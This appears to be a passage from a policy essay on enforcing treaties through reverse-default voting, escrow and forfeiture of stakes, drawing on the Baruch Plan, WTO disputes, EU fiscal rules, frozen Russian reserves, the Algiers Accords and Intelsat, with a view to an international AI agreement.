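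Righetti, one researcher in the review, suggests tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the steps of making a bioweapon. Such a trial would provide much stronger evidence, but it would take time and cover only one danger. Others would require developers to prove that their models are safe. It would be easy to tell whether a developer had missed the deadline for submitting that proof, but somebody would still have to judge whether the proof was adequate.

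### Who could certify an AI breach

Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes oversight and the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. The institutes have the expertise, but they answer to governments that would be parties to the agreement. In Scher and colleagues' plan, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates verification. If a forfeiture needed the consent of both governments, neither would be likely to vote to forfeit its own stake.

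The technical body should therefore certify narrow facts, such as a locked door or a count of chips, without the council's approval. The experts who sign could come from several institutes, excluding those of the accused state and its accuser. They would need a deadline and a fixed budget that no government could cut during an investigation. Capability tests could still justify a closer look at a developer's records.

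A government's own suspicion would similarly be grounds for an inspection. Intelligence agencies may be the first to notice a hidden data centre, but they will often be unwilling to explain how they found it. If their suspicion could directly cause a forfeiture, the agreement would be as exposed to mistaken complaints as the Iran snapback was. If a government could use it only to have a specific site inspected, it could act on its intelligence without revealing the source, and the accused state could respond by opening the building. The clause would have to limit how many inspections each government could demand in a year, since a rival could otherwise use them to spy or to disrupt legitimate work.

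## Voting rules under which the penalty takes effect unless it is stopped

After inspectors have certified a breach, most agreements still require a vote before the offender loses anything, and the offender's friends take part in it. The United States tried to solve this problem in 1946. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with the raw material. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for penalties fixed in advance for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and for the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto over those penalties. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might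 build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

According to the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko responded to Baruch's plan by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. He rejected the plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, explains that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The objection was reasonable, because most UN members leaned towards Washington in 1946 and the Soviet Union would have depended on their goodwill without the veto. Even delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time.

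The veto was probably not the only obstacle. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had prepared the technical side of the plan, thought the clause pointless because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission backed the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch wanted it to give up.

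Baruch's plan would have prevented any single state from blocking a penalty, but a majority would still have had to vote to impose one. Under a reversed default, the penalty takes effect unless a majority votes against it.

### How many votes it should take to stop a penalty

Suppose that nine states, instead of three, sign the fishing agreement, with one vote each. Inspectors find that Corvia's trawlers have broken the rules. Brenna and two friends want Corvia to pay, Corvia and two friends do not, and the other three states abstain to avoid offending anyone. If the penalty needs five votes in favour, Brenna has only three and Corvia keeps its deposit. If the penalty takes effect unless five states vote to stop it, Corvia has only three votes and loses its deposit, even though every government holds the same position as before.

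The reversal matters here only because three states abstain. If all nine had to vote for or against, one side would have at least five votes, and both rules would give the same result. But states often abstain when a vote is awkward, as they did in the Security Council's 2020 vote on the Iran arms embargo.

A drafter who wants more protection than this can require more votes to stop the penalty.

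| Votes needed to stop the penalty | Whom Corvia must win over | Fewest states that can keep the penalty in place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (simple majority) | Two of the three neutral states | 5 |
| 6 of 9 (two-thirds) | All three neutral states | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | All three, and one of Brenna's friends | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | All three, and both of Brenna's friends | 2 |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | Everyone, including Brenna | 1 |

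Each additional vote required to stop the penalty makes it harder to rescue a state, whether it is guilty or innocent. If the vote must be unanimous, Corvia can escape a false alarm only if Brenna, which made the complaint, admits it was wrong. A high threshold is therefore safe only if somebody independent has already examined the evidence, a safeguard the Iran snapback lacked.

The drafter must also decide whether the accused state may vote and whether some votes count for more than others. If a simple majority could stop a penalty in Forethought's AI project, the United States, with 52% of the votes, could stop any penalty alone, including one against itself. To prevent this, the threshold has to be higher than the largest member's share, or that member has to abstain from votes on its own conduct.

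### The World Trade Organization

Under the GATT, the parties adopted rulings by consensus, so a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it. The parties authorised retaliation only once in nearly half a century. In the 1950s they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American wheat flour, but the Dutch never imposed the restrictions.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, reversed the rule. Its members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which must set up a panel of judges, adopt the panel's report and authorise retaliation unless there is a consensus *against* doing so. According to the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a consensus exists only if no member present objects. The government that won the case can therefore save the ruling by objecting, even if the other 165 members want to reject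 it.

| Step | Time limit | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments consult | 60 days | A settlement |
| The members set up a panel | The second meeting with the request on the agenda | Consensus against it |
| The panel reports | Normally six months, and at most nine | A settlement |
| The members adopt the report | 60 days | Consensus against it, or an appeal |
| The Appellate Body rules on any appeal | Normally 60 days, and at most 90 | A settlement |
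| The members adopt the appeal ruling | 30 days | Consensus against it |
| The loser changes its policy | A "reasonable period", normally up to 15 months | Not applicable |
| The members authorise retaliation | 30 days after that period, or longer if an arbitrator must set the amount | Consensus against it |

If everyone keeps to this timetable, a complainant waits about two and a half years before it may retaliate. The wait can be far longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus in 2004 and received permission to retaliate in 2019. The retaliation, usually higher tariffs, may not exceed the continuing damage, and it must end when the offender complies. So a government can break the rules for years, withdraw the offending measure at the end of the reasonable period, and face no retaliation. In the earlier fishing example, Corvia could keep its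 catch as long as it called its boats home before the deadline.

Governments have brought more than 600 WTO disputes since 1995, and the members have authorised retaliation in no more than about twenty. The number is low partly because the vast majority of rulings lead to compliance, as the foreword to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) reports. But the law professor Cherie Taylor finds that losing governments have manipulated the rules to delay compliance for long periods, and sometimes to avoid it altogether. These exceptions are often the disputes in which a powerful government cares most about the outcome.

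The vote also leaves the victim to carry out the penalty. In 2013 WTO members authorised Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States, by up to $21 million a year, over American restrictions on online gambling. But a small island country that imports much of what it consumes from the United States can do little to hurt the United States without hurting itself more. Antigua never used the permission, and the United States kept its restrictions.

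### An appeal to a court with no judges

WTO rulings take effect unless all members agree to reject them, but appointing appeal judges still requires consensus, so any one member can block it. The Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. From 2017 the United States refused to let the selection of new judges begin. It complained that the judges had been making new law, treating earlier rulings as binding and exceeding the 90-day limit for appeals. In December 2019 the terms of two of the three remaining judges ended, leaving too few to hear new cases. About 130 governments eventually supported a proposal to fill the seats, which the United States blocked more than eighty times.

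A single government still can't veto a WTO ruling against itself, but since 2019 it has been able to block one by appealing. WTO members may not consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal against it is complete, and the body that hears appeals cannot sit. The appeal therefore never ends, the ruling never becomes binding, and the complainant never gets permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States, India and others have done the same.

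In 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other members agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. The WTO's rules already allowed arbitration by mutual consent and let the winner seek authorisation to retaliate, so these governments restored the whole sequence among themselves. The arrangement doesn't cover disputes with governments that haven't joined, such as the United States. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty court, although this brings back the unilateral judgement that the WTO was meant to replace.

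The American complaints had some merit, and any large power would have found it hard to accept a court that nobody could restrain. But under the rules, the United States could only approve appointments or bring the court to a halt, so it had no moderate way to press its case.

The panels, meanwhile, have kept working. If the two sides can't agree on a panel's members within twenty days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them, who must do so within ten days. If the drafters had written a similar rule for the appeal judges, or let them stay in office until someone replaced them, no government could have left the court without judges by withholding its consent.

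### A fine that nobody proposed

The European Union tells its members to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Until 2011, each step towards a fine needed a qualified majority in the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Today a qualified majority means at least 55% of the voting states, representing at least 65% of those states' combined population. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to move France and Germany closer to sanctions for their deficits. Too few ministers agreed, and several of those who refused came from countries that were running large deficits themselves.

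After the euro debt crisis began, the EU changed its rules so that a qualified majority is needed to block a deficit fine, rather than to impose one. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), the Council must still find that a euro country has failed to take effective action on its deficit. The Commission then has twenty days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP, which stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. The accused country has no vote.

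The first real test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost Spain about €2.2 billion and Portugal about €360 million. But the regulation also lets the accused country ask for leniency and lets the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none. Both governments asked, the Commission recommended a fine of zero on 27 July, and the ministers let the recommendation stand.

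The Commission had economic reasons for proposing no fine, since both countries had gone through a deep recession and painful reforms. It also had political reasons, since Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier and few officials wanted to start fining southern Europeans. The reversed vote made the Commission's choice harder to overturn, because it protects any recommendation the Commission makes, including one for no fine. A minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the recommendation.

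In May 2016, an interviewer asked Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, why it had given France so much leeway on its deficit. He answered, "because it is France". The Commission was taking account of political sensitivities before the vote began, even though ministers' friendships no longer decided the result.

The same regulation contains a second fine, for misreporting budget statistics, which the Council must actively vote to impose. The Council fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over false figures from the region of Valencia, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over Salzburg's accounts. By the next reform, in 2024, no country had paid a fine for its deficit, although those fines take effect unless the Council votes to stop them. The statistics cases were easier because the sums were small, the facts were fairly clear and the culprits were regional officials. This suggests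 that the size of the penalty and the clarity of the breach mattered more than whether a vote was needed to impose the fine or to stop it.

The 2024 reform addressed the first of these points. A fine can now be up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action. A country would have to hold out for at least two years before it had paid the 0.2% that Spain and Portugal avoided. The Commission had argued, plausibly, that it would find smaller fines easier to use, and a rising total gives the government a reason to comply sooner. But the Commission can still choose whether to recommend a fine, and a government that expects leniency has little to fear from a fine of any size.

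A drafter could require a technical body to issue the recommendation within a fixed period and forbid it to change the amount. Alternatively, the agreement could apply the standard fine automatically if the proposer recommends nothing. Any request for leniency would then go to the members, who would need a large majority to grant it.

### Penalties that end unless someone renews them

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Under the EU's ordinary sanctions procedure, the freeze at first expired every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so a single refusal would have let Russia recover about €210 billion.

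Repeated renewals are risky even when each one looks safe. If every renewal had a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through all ten renewals in a five-year period would be about 60%. A reluctant government can also demand something each time. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal of the wider sanctions until the Commission gave it assurances about its energy supplies. Russia had good reason to wait for the next deadline before offering any concessions.

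On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which prohibits any transfer of the assets. It relied on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, according to Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). The freeze no longer needs renewing. The Council must now act to end it, by a qualified majority and on a proposal from the Commission (Kreilinger, *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025).

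At least fifteen governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to vote to end the freeze. Any thirteen governments can keep it in place, as can any four with more than 35% of the population.

The regulation describes the freeze as temporary and requires the Commission to review it every year, starting by 31 December 2026. The freeze is supposed to end when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine enough for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold for any of these conditions, and the Commission and the Council would have to judge whether Russia had met them. Russia could stop the war and pay, and thirteen governments might still not want to return the money. Making a penalty last by default also makes the promise to lift it less believable, and that promise might help persuade Russia to comply.

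### How secure the new freeze is

In *From Security to Economics*, the lawyers Leichsenring and Popp argue that the Council had no right to use an economic article for a foreign policy measure. They point out that the new prohibition is almost identical to the old sanction, which required unanimity. They think a Russian lawsuit would probably fail but that a member state could get the regulation annulled. The Council argues in the regulation's preamble that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy. That is a real economic interest, but the critics are surely right that the main purpose was to get around a veto. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta seem to have been uneasy too. Kreilinger reports that they issued a joint statement saying the decision should not set a precedent.

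The Russian central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Even if the bank won, it would probably not get the money back at once, because the older sanctions still apply alongside the new regulation. In June 2026 the governments renewed those sanctions for twelve months instead of the usual six, until 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That renewal still needed unanimity, but the longer term gives a single government one chance a year to threaten to refuse, instead of two. By the time of the renewal, Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister who had most often made such threats, had lost office.

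The majority has also avoided a veto by deciding who may vote. When the EU began using the profits on the frozen assets to buy weapons for Ukraine, it excluded Hungary from the vote because it did not count Hungary as a contributor to the fund. Orbán's government sued, and the General Court dismissed the case, according to Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine* (2026). A forfeiture clause should list the voters in advance, because otherwise the parties will argue about who may vote whenever the result looks close.

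By late 2026 the EU had still not confiscated the frozen assets. The new default prolongs the suspension, but forfeiture, or even using the money to back a loan, requires a new decision. European leaders failed to agree on such a loan in December 2025 and instead borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain asked the EU to reconsider using the assets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again* (2026). An EU official told Euronews that he saw no willingness to do so (*Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions about Russian assets*, 2026).

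In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, said that adding Russia's frozen assets to negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible". Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, reports that the Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion, on the same day. Governments had been unable to agree to take the money, but had found it much easier to agree to keep it frozen.

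### Making each step work when nobody acts

In each of these cases, reversing the voting rule moved the political choice to another point in the process. Under the EU's budget rules, it moved earlier, to the Commission's decision on what to recommend. At the WTO, it moved to the appointment of judges, on which every ruling under appeal depended. The Iran snapback had both problems, first in the E3's delay and later in the deadlock over the panel of experts.

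A drafter can look for such gaps by asking, at every step, what happens if nobody does anything. Suppose the inspector's term under the fishing agreement ends and the nine states can't agree on a successor. If the post stays empty, Corvia can avoid the penalty by blocking every candidate. The clause could keep the old inspector in office until a new one takes over, or let the head of an outside body choose one after thirty days. The inspector's salary needs the same protection, for example from a fund the states fill when they sign.

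Appeals are harder because any default favours one side. If the penalty takes effect only after the appeal ends, Corvia gains from delay, as losing governments do at the WTO. If it takes effect unless the appeal succeeds within ninety days, Brenna gains from delay and might try to keep the judges from meeting. The clause could require the bank to set the deposit aside during the appeal, so that neither state has it, and let an outsider fill any empty seat on the court. If the court still missed its deadline, the original finding would stand, but Corvia could recover the deposit with interest if the judges later ruled in its favour. An innocent Corvia would still bear some risk, but less than if Brenna had already received and spent the money.

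## Placing the stake with a third party

Once inspectors have certified Corvia's breach and no majority has stopped the penalty, somebody must still move the money. Corvia would probably refuse to pay the $30 million from its own treasury, but if a bank abroad already holds it, the penalty depends on whether the bank pays it out. In this arrangement, which lawyers call *escrow*, the owner places its stake with a third party, the custodian, that must release it on stated conditions.

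### The Algiers Accords

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. By January 1981 the two governments were ready to exchange 52 hostages for several billion dollars, but neither trusted the other enough to go first. Algeria mediated and published the terms as its own declarations on 19 January.

The United States first moved about $8 billion into escrow accounts. Once Algeria certified that the 52 Americans had safely left Iran, the Algerian central bank had to order the money's release. Until then, either government could cancel the arrangement on 72 hours' notice. If Iran cancelled, or if the United States did and the 72 hours passed without a certificate, the money would go back to the United States. The hostages flew out the next day. The trigger was a fact nobody could plausibly dispute, certified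 by a government both sides had accepted.

A second arrangement had to last much longer. American companies were suing Iran over unpaid bills and seized property, and some had court orders freezing Iranian assets. Under the accords, they had to drop those lawsuits and take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. In return, $1 billion of Iran's money went into a Security Account to pay the tribunal's awards. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill it promptly. That duty would end when the tribunal's president certified that every award against Iran had been paid, and Iran would then get back whatever remained.

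The custodian was the N.V. Settlement Bank, which the Dutch central bank managed and which kept the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. When an American company won an award, the tribunal's president notified the Algerians, who instructed the Settlement Bank to pay. Iran could defend itself before the tribunal but had no further say once it lost. By the end of March 2002 the account had paid out about $2.52 billion, according to *A Report on the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (White House, 2002).

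The account would also pay a settlement between Iran and a company if the tribunal recorded it as an award. By June 1983 the tribunal had refused twice to record a settlement, once because the amount was significantly more than the company had claimed. Without that check, Iran could have recovered part of its deposit by overpaying a friendly claimant who passed the surplus back.

### Why the refills stopped

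By the end of September 1990 the balance had fallen short 34 times and Iran had refilled it every time, according to a presidential report archived online by The American Presidency Project. Iran did not need new money for every refill, because it could use the interest on the account. Iran had wanted that interest paid to it at once, while the United States wanted it added to the security. In *Case A/1* (1982), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal put the interest in a separate account at the same bank, which Iran could draw on only for refills.

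By September 1993 this interest had supplied $874 million, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1993). Iran had also paid in proceeds from oil sales to the United States, each of which needed an American licence. The payments up to 2002 and the $93 million then left in the account total about $2.61 billion, so about $1.6 billion must have entered after the first billion, more than half of it interest that the custodian already held.

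The last deposit from oil sales came on 8 October 1992. On 5 November, several large awards cut the balance to $253.6 million. The Dutch bank notified Iran by telex the same day, but Iran did not restore the balance, and in September 1993 the United States complained to the tribunal.

Iran argued that the account already held enough money, because the two private claims still pending were worth at most $62 million before interest. It also promised to add money if an award exceeded the balance. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) rejected this defence after seven years. The accords required $500 million, not just enough to cover the remaining claims, and nobody could know how much was enough without first deciding those claims. The judges found Iran in breach but declined to order it to replenish the account, because they expected it to comply.

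Iran did not comply, and the United States returned to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges "requested" that Iran refill the account and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They also refused to suspend Iran's own claims against the United States while payment was outstanding.

Iran had a fair practical point. Its representatives could tell the tribunal in 2003 that no private American award remained unpaid, so the Security Account had achieved its main purpose. But the case is unusually good evidence on custody, because the parties, the treaty and the tribunal were the same throughout. Creditors still received payment from the money already in the account, even during the Iran-Iraq War and years of hostility with Washington, because those payments required nothing of Iran. Refilling the account required a decision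 in Tehran. Iran stopped refilling it once doing so became inconvenient, and did not resume after two rulings.

The United States had asked the tribunal for a better remedy, which was to let it pay any money it was ordered to pay Iran into the account until the account was full again. The judges refused this too, although the two governments had agreed in 1996 to put part of one such settlement into the account. A drafter could write this rule into the agreement from the start, so that money due to a party first tops up its deposit. Collecting the whole deposit at signing would be safer still.

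### A bank's promise to pay on demand

Corvia's finance minister may not want to leave $30 million abroad for years. Corvia could instead buy a *demand guarantee*, a bank's promise to pay a fixed sum when someone presents the right documents. Builders and exporters use these routinely. The buyer of a power station, for example, may want a tenth of the price back at once if the contractor fails, without first winning a lawsuit.

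To collect, the buyer sends the bank a written demand and a statement of how the contractor broke the contract. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules, the bank has five business days to compare these papers with the terms of the guarantee. If the papers match the terms, the bank pays, even if the contractor denies breaking the contract. The bank then recovers the money from the contractor. The contractor can sue the buyer, but the buyer has the money during the dispute.

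A dishonest buyer can therefore demand payment without a breach, or threaten to do so to get a lower price. Courts in the main trading countries generally stop a payment only for clear fraud. After the Iranian revolution, the new government demanded about $30 million under a guarantee backing a telecommunications contract that American Bell had signed with the Shah's government. In August 1979 a federal judge in New York refused to block the payment because Bell had not proved fraud. After the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran that November, the US Treasury let companies in Bell's position put the disputed sums into blocked accounts instead of paying Iran. So even if a bank is neutral in a dispute between its customers, its government can intervene on one side.

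The parties can prevent most abuse by requiring a document that the beneficiary cannot write for itself, such as an independent engineer's certificate or an arbitrator's award. If Corvia's bank had to pay on Brenna's own statement that a breach had occurred, the guarantee would repeat the main fault of the Iran snapback. The bank should pay only on the inspector's certificate.

The bank will expect Corvia to reimburse it, so a bank that depends on Corvia's government for its licence or its business is a poor choice. Guarantees also expire, so a state that plans to cheat could let its guarantee lapse. Commercial parties deal with this by adding a clause that lets the beneficiary collect if the guarantee is not extended in time. In the fishing agreement, the bank could move the $30 million into escrow if Corvia had not renewed the guarantee a month before it expired.

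### Deposits that get everyone to contribute

Escrow can also help when each state would rather leave a common task to the others. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a two-stage scheme. First, each party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any party refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody has any obligation. If everyone pays, each party gets its deposit back in the second stage only if it contributes its agreed share.

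Suppose Ardal, Brenna and Corvia each agree to spend $10 million on restoring the spawning ground, and every dollar anyone spends is worth 60 cents to each of them. If all three contribute, each receives benefits worth $18 million, for a net gain of $8 million. If only Corvia holds back, it pays nothing and still receives $12 million in benefits from the others' spending. Each government can make the same calculation, so without a deposit none of them contributes.

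In general, let c be a party's share, a what each unit of it costs that party, and b what each unit is worth to it. Holding back saves a × c but loses b × c in benefits, so the deposit D must satisfy

D > (a − b) × c.

Here that is 0.4 times $10 million, or $4 million. With a $5 million deposit, Corvia gains $8 million if it contributes and $7 million if it holds back. The deposit can be smaller than the contribution because a state that holds back also damages a project it benefits from.

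The rule that everyone must pay a deposit prevents a state from staying out and profiting from the others' commitments, because its refusal cancels them. Other schemes failed to solve this problem. If Ardal and Brenna have paid, Corvia would lose its $8 million gain by refusing. But the rule also lets any state block the whole agreement, and one that cares little about fish may demand something in return for joining. Gerber and Wichardt also show that if the institution charges even a small fee, there are two stable outcomes. Either everyone pays the deposit or nobody does, since no state wants to pay a fee for an agreement it expects to fail.

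Laboratory evidence on whether people would choose to join is mildly encouraging. In a 2006 experiment that Gerber and Wichardt cite, people chose between a group whose members could punish free-riders and a group without punishment. They learned to choose the group with punishment, and most then contributed fully. However, those players punished one another directly and did not have to hand over a deposit beforehand, the step a finance ministry is most likely to resist.

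The $4 million minimum also assumes that a state always loses its deposit if it holds back. If forfeiture required five decisions, each with an 80% chance of going against Corvia, as in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $12.2 million. Gerber and Wichardt reduce this problem by making each party prove that it contributed. The institution then only has to resist demands for repayment, which is easier than collecting a fine. This works well for a duty to spend money, because Corvia can produce receipts, but badly for a ban, because Corvia can't easily prove that none of its boats fished at night.

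A deposit also ties up money that a party could otherwise contribute. A state with $14 million can promise at most $10 million, because it needs the other $4 million for the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into steps. Two rounds of $5 million would each need a deposit of just over $2 million, and a state could use the same money for both deposits. In the scheme's later version, the institution refunds each deposit as soon as its owner contributes (Gerber and Wichardt 2009, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*).

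### Why the Russian reserves stayed frozen

Iran agreed in 1981 that its deposit would pay its creditors, but Russia made no such agreement when its central bank left money in Europe. About €185 billion of Russia's frozen reserves are at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities and settles trades for banks around the world, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate on Russian* (2026). No clause specifies when Euroclear should pay out this stake.

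Freezing this money and forfeiting it differ in law, because when a state answers another's wrongdoing with measures that would normally be illegal, it is supposed to choose ones it can reverse. Foreign central banks' reserves are also broadly immune from seizure. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia owes Ukraine far more than the frozen sum, so taking it would only collect a debt. The moral argument is strong, but no court or tribunal that Russia accepts has determined the debt, whereas the tribunal in The Hague determined Iran's debts one award at a time.

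The income on the reserves has been easier to use than the principal. As Russia's bonds matured, Euroclear could not pay the proceeds to Russia, so it invested the cash and earned interest. In *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, Firestone (2026) distinguishes Russia's own money from the cash that the sanctions created, and argues that this cash does not belong to Russia. European governments have acted on a similar distinction. In *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan instead of Russia's frozen*, Zoria (2026) reports that the earnings support an earlier loan to Ukraine, while one government's objections protect the principal.

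That government, Belgium's, had several reasons to object. A 1989 investment treaty with Moscow might expose Belgium to arbitration. In December 2025 Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about 18 trillion roubles, roughly the value of the frozen assets. Moscow could also seize around €16 billion that Euroclear's clients had in Russia. The foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said legal advice had shown "serious risks" that could spread to other European financial markets, according to Радіо Свобода's *Голова МЗС Бельгії пояснив позицію Брюсселя щодо передачі Україні заморожених російських коштів*.

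Belgium also profits from the freeze. Coigniez (2026) reports in *Hoe de bevroren Euroclear-tegoeden voor België zowel een zegen als een vloek* that the income from the assets can pay for all of Belgium's support to Ukraine, though he suspects that this may be a poisoned gift. Belgium's legal fears may be sincere, but its treasury gains while the money stays where it is and could face a ruinous claim if the money moves.

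Under the loan plan that European leaders failed to agree on in December 2025, Ukraine would have received the cash while Russia formally kept its claim on Euroclear. Belgium wanted the other governments to share any losses without limit, but they would not accept an unlimited commitment. Italy and a few others also had doubts about the plan. Belgium's government could reasonably refuse to bear such a risk for everyone else, because €185 billion is more than a quarter of what the country produces in a year. It resisted another attempt in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026). In October, Prime Minister Bart De Wever told parliament he was certain that the Commission would not propose using the assets again.

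| | Iran's Security Account | Russian reserves at Euroclear |
|---|---|---|
| Did the owner agree to the payments? | Yes, in 1981 | No |
| Who can order payment? | The tribunal, through Algeria's central bank | European governments, by a new decision |
| Who gains while the money stays put? | Iran, which keeps the interest | Ukraine, Euroclear and the Belgian treasury |
| Who covers the custodian's losses? | Iran and the United States | European governments could not agree |
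| What happened to the principal? | It paid American claimants | It was still frozen in late 2026 |

### Choosing a custodian and limiting what it judges

The Dutch bank could act without fear of liability because governments had agreed on its legal protections before it had to pay anyone. The Dutch government consented to the arrangement in an exchange of notes with the United States. Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981) barred creditors from attaching the funds in either country and gave the bank broad immunity from lawsuits over its work. The tribunal ruled in 1982 that the bank could recover any loss it was entitled to claim from Iran, the United States or both. A treaty drafter should obtain the same promises from the custodian's host state and every party before any money arrives.

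The custodian should also earn the same whether it keeps the stake or pays it out. The two governments paid the Dutch bank a fixed $150,000 a month, split equally between them, and the bank could not keep any earnings on the funds. Under the same terms, Euroclear and Belgium would still have feared a lawsuit, but they would not have made money from the freeze.

A good host state has little property within the depositor's reach and does not depend on the depositor for gas, trade or defence. The stake should also be small compared with the host's economy. Most large dollar payments pass through American banks, so a deposit meant to restrain the United States would be safer in another currency. The Dutch bank could not invest the Security Account's money in either the United States or Iran, which kept the money away from both governments' officials.

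The parties can also divide the stake among several banks. Suppose each bank has a 90% chance of obeying a valid instruction. If one bank holds the whole $30 million, there is a 10% chance that Corvia loses nothing. If three banks in different countries hold $10 million each and decide independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least two of them pay and Corvia loses at least $20 million. The advantage shrinks if all three host governments are likely to give in to the same pressure.

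The custodian should base its decision only on documents. It may check whether the certificate is genuine, whether the right inspector signed it, whether the waiting period has passed and whether the members voted to stop the penalty. It should not consider whether the breach was serious, whether the evidence was good or whether forfeiture would upset peace talks. If Corvia writes that the inspector was wrong, the custodian should still pay unless the court named in the agreement has ordered it to wait.

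Such narrow duties work only if the instructions are complete. The 1981 agreements forbade Algeria's central bank to go beyond its written instructions, which did not cover the interest, so the bank held the interest until the tribunal ruled. The fishing states should therefore tell their bank what to do if it receives two conflicting certificates, if the inspector's post is vacant or if a local court orders it not to pay. They should also set a date for returning the deposits. Iran could recover the balance of the Security Account only after the tribunal's president certified that Iran owed nothing more, and in 2004, twenty-three years after the agreements, the president still had not done so.

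## How shares in joint projects have been suspended or forfeited

A share in a jointly owned project is harder to forfeit than a cash deposit, which a bank can hand over in a day, because the share combines votes, technical data, a portion of what the project produces and a claim on its assets. The project itself supplies the first three, so its managers can often withhold them without outside help. Taking away the claim on the assets usually requires a rule written in advance, or a court.

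### Intelsat's default rules

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, and permanent ones took effect in 1973 (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The paper suggests copying Intelsat's structure for an AI project. Under the permanent agreements, each member government could name a telecommunications company or agency as its "Signatory", which put up the capital and received the returns.

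When INTELSAT negotiators met in 1969, they had not decided how to treat members that failed to pay. Their agenda, in INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), lists "Suspension of Rights - Automatic ?" The final text, reproduced in JAXA's *Space Law*, made suspension automatic only for unpaid capital.

A Signatory that was three months late with a capital payment lost its rights without a complaint or a vote, but kept all its obligations. If it had still not paid after another three months, the Board of Governors could recommend its expulsion to the Meeting of Signatories, which decided. If the Meeting refused to expel the Signatory, the suspension continued until the Signatory paid.

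For other breaches by a Signatory, the board had to pass a resolution noting the failure and allow three months for a remedy before suspending the Signatory. The Assembly of Parties, in which all the member governments sat, could expel a government as soon as it found that the government had broken the treaty, with no fixed period for a remedy.

The drafters thus made the reversible penalty automatic and required a vote for the permanent one. Automatic suspension was safe because a missed payment is easy to establish and a Signatory suspended by mistake could get its rights back. A government could also keep its country's share when its telephone company was short of money, by naming a new Signatory that took over the old one's debts.

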